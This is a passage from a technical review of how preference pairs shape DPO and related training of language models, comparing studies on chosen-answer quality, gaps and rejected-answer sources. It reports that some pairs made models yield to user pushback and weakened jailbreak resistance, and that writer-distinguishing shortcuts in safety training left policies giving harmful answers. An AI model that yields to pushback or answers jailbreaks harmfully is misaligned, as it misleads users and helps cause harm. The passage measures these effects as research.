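The case for refitting a discriminator that takes in length or the full text is now stronger than the case for using one at all. To settle whether the discriminator itself adds anything, a team could start every run from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same prompts and stored teacher answers, and compare a refitted discriminator with these alternatives:

| Alternative | What it would mean if this did as well |
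|---|---|
| More SFT on the teacher's answers | The discriminator adds nothing to the teacher's text |
| DPO on pairs of teacher and policy answers | The contrast is enough without a separate network |
| GRPO with the discriminator's scores shuffled within each group | The gain doesn't depend on the information in the scores |
| GRPO with a reward for reaching the same average length | Longer answers are enough |
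| GRPO with a frozen discriminator | Refitting isn't needed |
| GRPO with direct ratings from another model | The discriminator is useful mainly when no rater is available |

Each method should get equal tuning, including its own values of $\beta$ where it has one. The team should choose checkpoints on separate prompts, ideally with a different judge, and generate all test answers the same way. The GRPO runs use more compute per update because they also generate new answers, so DPO and SFT should get a second version with as many GPU-hours as GAD.

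The final scores should come from at least two judges unrelated to the teacher, with and without matching responses for length, and from a benchmark with known answers. Pairing runs by seed is important when the effect is only one or two points. If the gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, three pairs of runs give a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, and five pairs give about 0.6.

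A team with a limited budget should run DPO first, since it took about a tenth of GAD's training time in the SODA study. The team can then test whether adding a discriminator improves on DPO, which is a harder baseline to beat than SFT.

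## Separating the quality of the chosen answer from the gap between the pair

DPO on pairs of teacher and policy answers can recover much of what a discriminator adds. This gain may come from the quality of the chosen answers or from how much better they are than the rejected ones. If quality drives the gain, a team needs the strongest model it can afford to write the chosen answers, but if the gap does, two cheap models of unequal ability may be enough.

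### Crossing answer sources

Improving only the chosen answers can't settle the question, because that also widens the gap. Suppose the policy's final score depends on the quality of the chosen answers, $q_w$, and of the rejected ones, $q_l$, as

$$M = a + b\,q_w + g\,(q_w - q_l),$$

where $b$ is the effect of quality and $g$ the effect of the gap. Raising $q_w$ by one point with the same rejected answers adds $b + g$, so the score can rise even if $b$ is zero. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs writers of several strengths, paired so that the same gap occurs at different levels of quality. A hypothetical example:

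| Chosen quality | Rejected quality | Gap | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 52 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 57 |

Widening the gap by two points adds 4 to the score at either level of quality, while improving both answers by four points adds only 1. The policy's own answers need a rating on the same scale, because an answer rated 4 may be worse than what one policy already writes and better than what another does. Training on reversed pairs, with the weaker answer marked as chosen, is a useful control for whether the direction of the gap matters. SFT on the chosen answers is also useful, because it shows what the policy learns from them without any contrast.

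### Improving a model with weaker models' answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pair can improve a policy even when both answers are worse than the policy's own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. In that case, SFT on the same chosen answers should have no effect or make the policy worse.

Their main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had finished SFT but not preference training. Its developers had built preference pairs from the answers of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o rate the answers at a cost of about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen answer and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one, without a judge. The table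 gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Chosen writer's own score | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The last two rows are effectively a tie, especially since 63.4 is the best of five seeds. The Tülu 3 team also picked its best seed. The same Qwen pairing raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while the model's original pairs raised it to 54.8. Replacing DPO with SimPO on Tülu gave 62.4.

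The averages understate the Qwen writer's strength. It scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the SFT model's 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 could partly come from good maths answers. IFEval, which uses programs to check instruction following, gives cleaner evidence because the policy started at 71.3, already above the Qwen writer's 64.0, and still rose to 78.6. Length isn't an obvious explanation either, because the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777.

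Geng and colleagues ran their controls in smaller experiments. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and trained it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs gave 63.2, and SFT on its own answers gave 62.7. The order fits the hypothesis, but differences this small could be noise. The training methods differed more clearly in a pilot that used older models' answers, where DPO on the pairs raised Llama 3.2 3B's average from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 54.0.

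### Twenty-one pairings

Geng and colleagues varied quality and gap together by pairing answers from each of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with answers from every smaller one. This made 21 datasets on the same 100,000 prompts. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

The policy's benchmark average rose with the gap between the two writers' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 pairs fit the same curve. Pairing 1.5B over 0.5B helped less than expected from its gap, probably because the chosen answers were far below the policy's level. Pairing 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B made the policy worse. During those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell, so the policy may have been unlearning answers better than its own.

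The researchers then took the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen answers. Gains from DPO grew until the writer was about as good as the policy, then changed little. This selection favours large writers, because the 72B model had six possible partners to write the rejected answers and the 1.5B model had only one, so the lack of further improvement is convincing. Under SFT, gains kept growing with the writer's strength, but even SFT on the 72B model's answers helped less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen.

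The curve for the gap is harder to interpret. Strong models' ratings probably lie close together, so most of the small gaps probably came from pairs whose rejected answers were also strong. The curve could therefore partly reflect the harm from training the model against good answers, and 21 pairings of seven writers aren't enough to fully separate that harm from the effect of the gap's size.

### Labelling pairs by model size

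Always choosing the larger model's answer is a crude rule, so Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label their best set of pairs. The two methods agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7), but worse on MATH and AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on them wrote answers about 200 characters longer and probably lost points to the length correction.

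A disagreement rate of one in five isn't unusual for preference data. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with the labels on 70–80% of pairs in four of the five public datasets they compared. But the size rule can be much less accurate on some tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks it against known answers for seven pairings. About a fifth of the answer pairs had one right and one wrong answer, and among these the larger model was right 84.5–89.1% of the time on search tasks but about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks.

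The rule also requires models from the same family. For example, Gemma 2 2B does better than Qwen 1.5 4B, so ranking them by size would reverse the pairs.

### Why the difference between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a random vector with $d$ independent normal coordinates, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \geq 0$. A student and two teachers apply the same rule with their own vectors, $\theta_0$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, in place of $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model's vector and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$.

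The student trains to prefer the better teacher's label to the weaker teacher's, with a simplified loss that has no reference model:

$$-\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

One step moves the student in proportion to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the step points along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

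The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are worse than the student. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, which can do harm. Training starts by improving the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth. The second term is large when the teachers' errors line up with the student's, because training then makes the student's existing errors worse. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and the term is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and randomly drawn teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition when $d$ exceeds 2,000.

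The guaranteed improvement can be very small. In this example the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is 0.096. If the errors are perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then declines towards 57% as training continues, which is below either teacher. The proof shows how weak pairs can point in a useful direction and why training on them for too long is risky. It doesn't explain a six-point gain, and it assumes unrelated errors, whereas language models learn from similar text and probably share many errors.

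### When the gap teaches style

DPO can push a trait that differs between two answers far beyond its level in either one. Geng and colleagues showed this by asking Llama 3.2 3B to include sections with bold headings and training it on answers with exactly two, three or nine of them.

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
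| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When trained to prefer three headings to two, the model ended up putting nearly every word in bold, although no training answer had more than three headings. The reversed pairs and the equal pairs show that the difference in headings caused this, not DPO in general. If a larger model tends to use slightly more bold text than a smaller one, a policy trained on pairs of their answers about autumn leaves could learn to use bold text but nothing about chlorophyll.

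Unwanted behaviour can spread in the same way. The Qwen pairs made Olmo 3 more likely to give in to pushback, and reversing them nearly removed the behaviour. The evidence on safety is less certain. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) less well than the 1.5B model, at 57.6% against 71.1%, and DPO on their pairs lowered Tülu's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%. But Llama 3.2 3B resists better than the 1B model, and DPO on their pairs still lowered Tülu's resistance to 82.0%. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1%. The direction of the gap can therefore explain only part of the drop, and the shared prompts may explain the rest.

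### Evidence that the chosen answer matters more

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting model. They showed that if one source $\pi_w$ writes the chosen answers and another source $\pi_l$ independently writes the rejected ones, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

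When the reference model writes the rejected answers, this matches the formula for a perfect frozen discriminator, and with $\beta = 1$ the policy can only become as good as the source of the chosen answers. The formula from Pan and colleagues doesn't support treating chosen quality as a ceiling more generally, as they do. Suppose the chosen source gives the correct leaf answer 30% of the time, the rejected source 20% and the reference model 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives it 63% of the time, more often than any of the three, which is the effect Geng and colleagues describe.

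A second result is that DPO can't make a good answer more likely if the answer never appears in the data. This result assumes that every answer is separate, but training a neural network on one answer also changes how it writes others.

The experiments are stronger evidence. Pan and colleagues used a Skywork reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained models on different combinations of these answers. These are some of the results for the 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three seeds. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

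| Training | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |

Compared with pairing the best answers with the worst, replacing the chosen answers with low-quality ones lowers the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while replacing the rejected answers with high-quality ones lowers it by only 2.9. The two losses are closer on the other three benchmarks, and on IFEval the rejected answers matter slightly more. SFT on the best answers nearly matches DPO on AlpacaEval but trails it by 3 to 5 points on the other benchmarks, so the contrast between answers seems to help in ways that the judge's win rate hardly reflects.

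Both replacements also narrow the gap, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets to hold one factor constant. The reward model's scores are negative here, and higher is better.

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

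On AlpacaEval, a wider gap with identical chosen answers added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other, while better chosen answers at similar gaps added 8.7 and 7.1. These comparisons separate the two factors most directly for this benchmark, and quality clearly mattered more. (Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap adds 3.0 to 4.6 points at constant quality, but the chosen answers in those comparisons differ in quality too.) Scores on GSM8K, a test of school maths, moved much less, ranging from 80.5 to 81.3 in five of the six runs.

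### Annotation, margins and mixing

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the steps that produce a preference dataset, again with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Seventeen models wrote answers, and in the main experiments Llama 3.1 70B rated each answer from 0 to 9. The study changed one choice at a time and averaged the results over several benchmarks.

| Choice | Best setting | Lead over the alternatives |
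|---|---|---|
| How to rate answers | One at a time, with a short instruction | 2.0 over rating two together, 3.1 over rating two together with detailed guidelines |
| Score of the chosen answer | 8 or 9 | 9.4 over 6 or below |
| Margin between the two scores | 2 or 3 | 1.3 over a margin of 1, 5.4 over 4 or more |
| Who wrote the answers | The policy and another model | 1.4 over other models only, 2.6 over the policy only |

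The experiment on chosen scores used the same mix of margins at each score level, so its results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that quality matters when the gap doesn't change. But choosing pairs by score can also change which prompts are included. If no model scores above 6 on a prompt, the prompt may be unclear or too hard, and training on it might help little regardless of the answers.

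A similar problem affects the result for margins. Pairs whose scores differ by 4 or more points probably come disproportionately from prompts where models' scores vary widely. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that such prompts made worse training data. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts for every pairing and saw no decline at large gaps.

Mixing sources worked best when the policy's answers appeared on both sides. The SFT model averaged 16.9 on three benchmarks, and a balanced mix raised this to 29.4. The average was 23.4 when the policy wrote every chosen answer and 15.9 when it wrote every rejected answer. In both of these one-sided arrangements, the source of an answer predicts its label perfectly, so the policy can lower the loss by recognising its own style. Using the policy only for rejected answers doesn't always fail, though. Pan and colleagues did this with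 their best answers as chosen and reached 37.6 on AlpacaEval.

He and colleagues added their choices one at a time, using 14,000 pairs at each step. The average rose from 40.4 with ordinary preference data to 45.7. Better ratings added 1.8 points, moderate margins 0.5, higher scores 1.4, mixed sources 0.7 and prompt selection 1.1. As in any staged ablation, these gains depend on the order in which the choices were added.

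### Replications and released models in 2026

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on reasoning. Training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer a 7B model's answers to a 3B model's worked about as well as training it on DeepSeek-R1's answers sorted into right and wrong. SFT on the 7B model's answers made the Nemotron model worse. Taking the chosen answers from stronger models, while still taking the rejected ones from the 3B model, hardly changed the maths results but steadily improved science and programming. The quality of the chosen answers and the gap between the pair rose together in that comparison, so the improvement could come from either.

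In the same study, Lee and colleagues also tried every combination of right and wrong answers from a single model as the chosen and rejected responses. All four combinations raised the maths score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the policy learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning. But wrong solutions probably have worse reasoning on average than right ones, so a small general benefit from DPO training, or noise, seems at least as likely an explanation. Training with random preference labels would show which explanation is correct.

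*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* presents the most serious challenge. In the original preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a judge had ranked answers from several models. The paper's experiments replaced these with answers from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the replacements changed it by an average of −0.1 points across several model pairs. Six other policies also gained less from data that preferred Qwen3 4B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's than from the original data.

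The authors attribute the failure to habits that distinguish the two writers. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen writer's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected writer's, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

For shares of 70% and 20%, this is 75%, and collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't reduce it. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting separated chosen from rejected answers well for one pairing (83%, where 50% is chance) and perfectly for another. Drawing the answers from nine models ranked by benchmark scores improved on the single pairings for three of four policies. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

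Writer-specific habits can't be the whole explanation, since Geng and colleagues' data also came from a single pair of writers and matched the original Tülu 3 data. The replication used different writers and mostly smaller policies, and its comparison with the original dataset changed both the answers and the ranking method. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* also reports that a 7B-over-3B pairing of search models lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

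Released models are trained on pairs with a strong chosen answer and a large gap. *Olmo 3* reports that, for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the model that wrote the chosen answers averages 83.2 over ten benchmarks and the one that wrote the rejected answers averages 35.1. The policy reached 72.9 after DPO, well below the model that wrote the chosen answers, so its gain doesn't show that weak supervision is enough. The contrast between the answers still mattered, since further SFT on the chosen answers alone made the policy worse. DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave the best overall result.

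The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 pairs for DPO on Instella-MoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than after SFT, a problem the same recipe didn't cause in a conventional model. Once the developers turned off the mechanisms that balance work among the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning ability. A team that had tested only the first version might have blamed the pairs for the lower accuracy.

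### How far the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if quality is measured relative to the policy. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers helps until they are about as good as the policy's own. Many of the answers that Pan and colleagues ranked low may fall below that level, where both studies' results suggest quality should matter. The gap may also only need to be large enough to outweigh noise, and the smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' experiments may already have met that threshold. The two studies used different rating scales, so checking these explanations would require using the same model to rate both sets of pairs and the policy's own answers.

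Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that the value of a pair depends on the policy. They estimated how much each training pair would help two small models on separate validation pairs, and found that some pairs that helped one model harmed the other. Pairs with middling estimates were the most useful for further training, because those with the highest estimates led to overfitting. A dataset that suits an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore do little for a 1-billion-parameter model.

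Relative quality doesn't explain every result. With Qwen 2.5 3B writing the chosen answers, Geng and colleagues' policy scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best answers. Both policies started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 17.8, about half the policy's score, so the quality of the chosen answers doesn't set an upper limit on this benchmark. Geng and colleagues had up to six times as many pairs as Pan and colleagues, which may have made up for the lower quality, but neither study tested this.

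The evidence on very large gaps also conflicts. He et al. found that they hurt performance, while Geng et al. found no effect. Lee et al. matched the results of training on their full dataset of 16,500 pairs by using only the 5,000 pairs that differed most in reasoning quality. Differences in prompts could explain the first result. A fair test would widen the gap while keeping the prompts fixed.

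The 3B-over-1.5B result gives a team choosing its own data good reason to try cheap pairs before paying for a stronger writer, but not to assume that they will work. The team could run a small test with one set of prompts and two chosen writers, one about as good as the policy and one much better. It would pair each chosen writer with two rejected writers, one behind by a small gap and one by a large gap, and keep both gap sizes the same across the chosen writers. For comparison, it would also train on reversed pairs and run SFT on the chosen answers. If the cheap writer does as well as the strong one at the large gap, the team should check formatting and jailbreak resistance before adopting it, because average benchmark scores can rise while both get worse.

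## Testing what the rejected answer contributes

Teams need both good answers to train on and worse ones to reject. They often use the policy's own answers as the rejected ones, on the theory that a model learns most from its own mistakes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* with an ablation that changes only the source of the rejected answers.

### Changing only the source

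Cai and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 policies of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They trained each policy with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 problems, then with DPO on another 24,248 problems. For DPO, every chosen answer was a GPT-4o solution that passed its unit tests (short programs that check the code), and every rejected answer failed at least one. All runs for a given policy used the same prompts, chosen answers, SFT checkpoint, loss and training budget. The effect of switching the source of the rejected answers is the change in the policy's success rate on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four sampled solutions to each.

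| Policy | More SFT, no rejected answers | Own answers from before SFT | Own answers from after SFT | Smaller Qwen models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 66.7–67.5 |

Training against any smaller model's failures produced a better policy than training against the policy's own. Answers from small Llama models also worked better than the policy's own in all nine combinations tested, so the advantage doesn't depend on using the same model family. But for the three smaller policies, training against their own answers was worse than more SFT on the chosen answers alone. At 7 billion parameters, training against answers from the best smaller model scored 3.9 points higher than training against the policy's own pre-SFT answers. Only 2.2 of those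 points are a gain over SFT, and the other 1.7 come from avoiding the harm done by training against the policy's own answers.

The advantage also depends on how the policy generates its test answers. When the 72-billion-parameter policy always took the most likely next token instead of sampling, it scored 68.3% with its own pre-SFT answers and 68.1–68.6% with smaller models' answers. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the same change shrank the lead of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers over its own post-SFT answers from about 4.5 points to 1.0. Much of the harm therefore seems to be that sampled solutions become less reliable. This may be because lowering the probability of answers the policy is likely to write spreads that probability over many alternatives, including other wrong ones.

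The maths results are weaker. On MATH-500, the best smaller Qwen source beat the policy's own answers by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but picking the best of three or four sources inflates this lead. For the 72-billion-parameter policy, three of the four smaller Qwen sources scored slightly below its own answers. All the code runs used the same $\beta$ and learning rate, which may suit some sources better than others.

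To test for a gradual effect, Cai and colleagues randomly replaced a share of the 14-billion-parameter policy's own pre-SFT answers with a smaller model's.

| Share from the smaller model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.73 | 61.58 | 62.04 | 62.67 | 63.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.58 | 60.87 | 61.80 | 62.08 | 62.63 |

The rise was steady with both models, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky training run. Replacing the first quarter with Llama's answers produced just over half the total gain, so even a partial replacement is worthwhile.

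Small models also take less compute to run, though the difference is smaller than their sizes suggest. Cai and colleagues estimated that the 0.5-billion-parameter model would need about 4% of the 14-billion-parameter model's compute. In a timed run, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave much longer answers and took 1.22 GPU-hours, compared with 2.37 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.53 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

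### Removing the content in stages

Cai and colleagues then took a strong smaller source for each policy and removed more and more of what its answers contained:

- **Code from other prompts** is real code that solves, or fails to solve, a different problem. The researchers renamed its main function to fit the new problem and kept only code that failed the new tests. This removes the link between the mistake and the problem.
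- **Shuffled code** has the same tokens in random order. This also removes the syntax and any meaningful program, leaving only the vocabulary of code.
- **Gibberish** is artificial text of the same length, which removes the vocabulary as well.
- **More SFT** on the chosen answers removes the rejected answer altogether.

| Policy, source | More SFT | Gibberish | Shuffled code | Code from other prompts | Original pairs |
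|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.5B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B, 3B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B, 7B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B, 7B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

For the 14-billion-parameter policy, training on the original pairs gained 1.74 points over more SFT. Gibberish accounts for 0.03 of these points, code vocabulary for 0.73, token order for 0.32 and the match between code and problem for 0.66. Shuffled code contains no program, so it has no bug the policy could learn to avoid. It still beat gibberish by 0.45 to 0.73 points at every policy size, so part of the gain isn't error correction.

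It's less clear what the policy learns from shuffled code. Chosen and shuffled answers share many tokens, so their effects on the policy may partly cancel, leaving an update that teaches it how code fits together. The policy can easily learn to reject gibberish without learning anything about code. DPO lowered the implicit reward of gibberish further than that of real code, but this brought little benefit at the three larger sizes.

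Correcting a mistake in a particular problem can explain only the last step, which added 1.17 points at 72 billion parameters and nothing at 7 billion. Lee and colleagues also found that correctness had a small effect. Rejecting wrong answers instead of right ones raised scores on science and technical questions by only about half a point.

Some of these steps could be noise. When a later experiment used new samples from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and fewer prompts, the 14-billion-parameter policy's score changed by 0.55 points, about as much as shuffled code typically gained over gibberish. Shuffled code beat gibberish for all four policies, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The SFT control also used DPO's learning rate, a tenth of the rate in the original SFT stage, and might have scored higher with better tuning.

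### Useful and adverse movement

To explain why sources differ, Cai and colleagues analysed a simplified version of DPO in which every answer has fixed features and training changes how strongly the policy favours each feature. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list. If the rejected code returns the smallest number, the policy learns to prefer the largest. But if the rejected code returns the greater of zero and the largest number, it shares the main idea with the correct answer. That idea cancels out, so the policy learns only that the zero is wrong.

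In this model, some direction of change in the policy would improve test performance fastest. The transfer score $k$ of a rejected answer is how much further the first update moves in that direction than it would with a comparison answer. Two numbers then describe a source:

$$a = \mathbb{E}|k|, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(-k,0)]}{a}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[k] = a(1-2c).$$

Here $a$ is the total movement along the useful direction, forwards or backwards, and $c$ is the adverse share, the fraction of that movement that goes backwards. If four answers have scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, then $a$ is 1.5, $c$ is one sixth and the net movement is 1. Cai and colleagues proved that a source with positive net movement beats the comparison source if training is short enough. With longer training, the guarantee weakens because the possible error grows with the square of the total step size. Nobody can observe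 $a$ or $c$ directly, so researchers can use the model to come up with experiments but not to predict which source will win.

One such experiment tested whether answers with a high probability under the reference model are near misses that provide little useful contrast. Each source model generated eight answers per prompt, from which the researchers selected one with a low probability per token, one with a high probability per token and one at random. They kept only prompts where the three selections passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 63.14% after training on low-probability selections and 61.88% after training on high-probability ones. For the other four sources, the difference was about half a percentage point.

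This supports choosing less likely rejected answers, but probability doesn't explain why the policy's own answers work so badly as rejected answers. Its low-probability answers had the same average log-probability per token (−0.363) as random answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. On the same prompts, the policy scored 59.91% with its own low-probability answers and 62.86% with the other model's random ones. Some other property of its own answers must explain most of that gap.

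A fall in the probability of the chosen answers doesn't explain it either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement when it happens even as the preference loss falls. It occurred in Cai's runs with all six sources for the 14-billion-parameter policy. The drop was almost identical with the policy's own post-SFT answers and with the 0.5-billion-parameter model's, but the final scores were 58.2% and 62.5%, respectively.

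Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, provide indirect evidence that penalising unlikely text helps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own maths answers, using only the 20% of tokens it had given the lowest probability. Replacing the teacher's scores with a constant penalty worked about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation, while a constant reward made the model collapse. The penalty may have helped by concentrating probability on the model's better options. That would be consistent with Cai and colleagues' finding that penalising likely answers did harm, but neither study tested this explanation on the other's task.

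### The case for the policy's own answers

In the SODA study, Chen and colleagues used the original model's answers as the rejected ones. They argued that rejected answers must come from the policy itself, because other models' failures may be things the policy would never write, and penalising those wastes training. On chat prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 49.2 with its own rejected answers, 48.0 with those of a similar-sized Llama model and 47.7 with deliberately bad ones from GPT-4o-mini. A Llama policy scored 49.1 with its own answers, 48.2 with Qwen's and 46.9 with GPT-4o-mini's.

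There is also a mathematical argument for using the policy's own wrong answers. For a single prompt,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is wrong}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

On average, pushing these answers down therefore moves the model towards higher accuracy. Without the filter for wrong answers, the average push is zero. This is why Pan and colleagues could prove that DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh, unfiltered policy answers is close to SFT when $\beta$ is small. The accuracy argument holds only while the answers represent the current policy. Cai's answers stayed fixed for about 95 updates, and the results suggest that the early advantage doesn't last.

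The two studies on the source of rejected answers, which have four researchers in common, don't directly contradict each other. Chen and colleagues used small policies, chat prompts and a judge model. They didn't check whether the rejected answers were worse than the chosen ones, or try ordinary answers from a smaller model. Cai and colleagues used larger policies and problems with checkable answers. The two studies' results seem most likely to differ because of the task. In chat, the policy may need to unlearn its own habits, while in code any plausible failure may work as the rejected answer.

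Other chat results fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10% of pairs with rejected answers from the policy raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. But its school maths score also rose, from 80.8 to 82.2, so the policy's own answers can be useful outside chat, at least in a mixture. Running SODA's chat experiment with smaller models from the same family would test the explanation more directly.

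Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025), in *ORPO-Distill*, also found an advantage in using the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. A 1.8-billion-parameter policy scored 49.3% on medical questions when trained this way and 41.7% when the rejected answers came from its 7-billion-parameter teacher. Because the policy was also the smaller model, the advantage may come from rejecting a weaker model's answers, whether or not they are the policy's own.

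The studies agree more closely that newer policy answers work less well as rejected answers. In Cai's code experiments, rejected answers from after SFT did worse than those from before it at every size, and SODA also did worse with refreshed answers. Singh and colleagues' 1.8-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.9% with fixed answers, 50.5% with answers refreshed every epoch and 55.8% with a mixture. They suggest that newer answers are less varied and closer to correct ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues generally for training on fresh answers, but its argument is weaker when a teacher writes all the chosen answers and the policy supplies only the rejected ones.

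### Shortcuts between two writers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that safety training can be dangerous when a model takes the shortcut of learning to tell two writers apart instead of good answers from bad. They trained policies with 10,000 safety prompts and used GPT-4o to judge how often the policies gave fully harmful answers to 100 jailbreak prompts.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
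|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer and the policy's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the policy's own | 16% | 3% | 29% |

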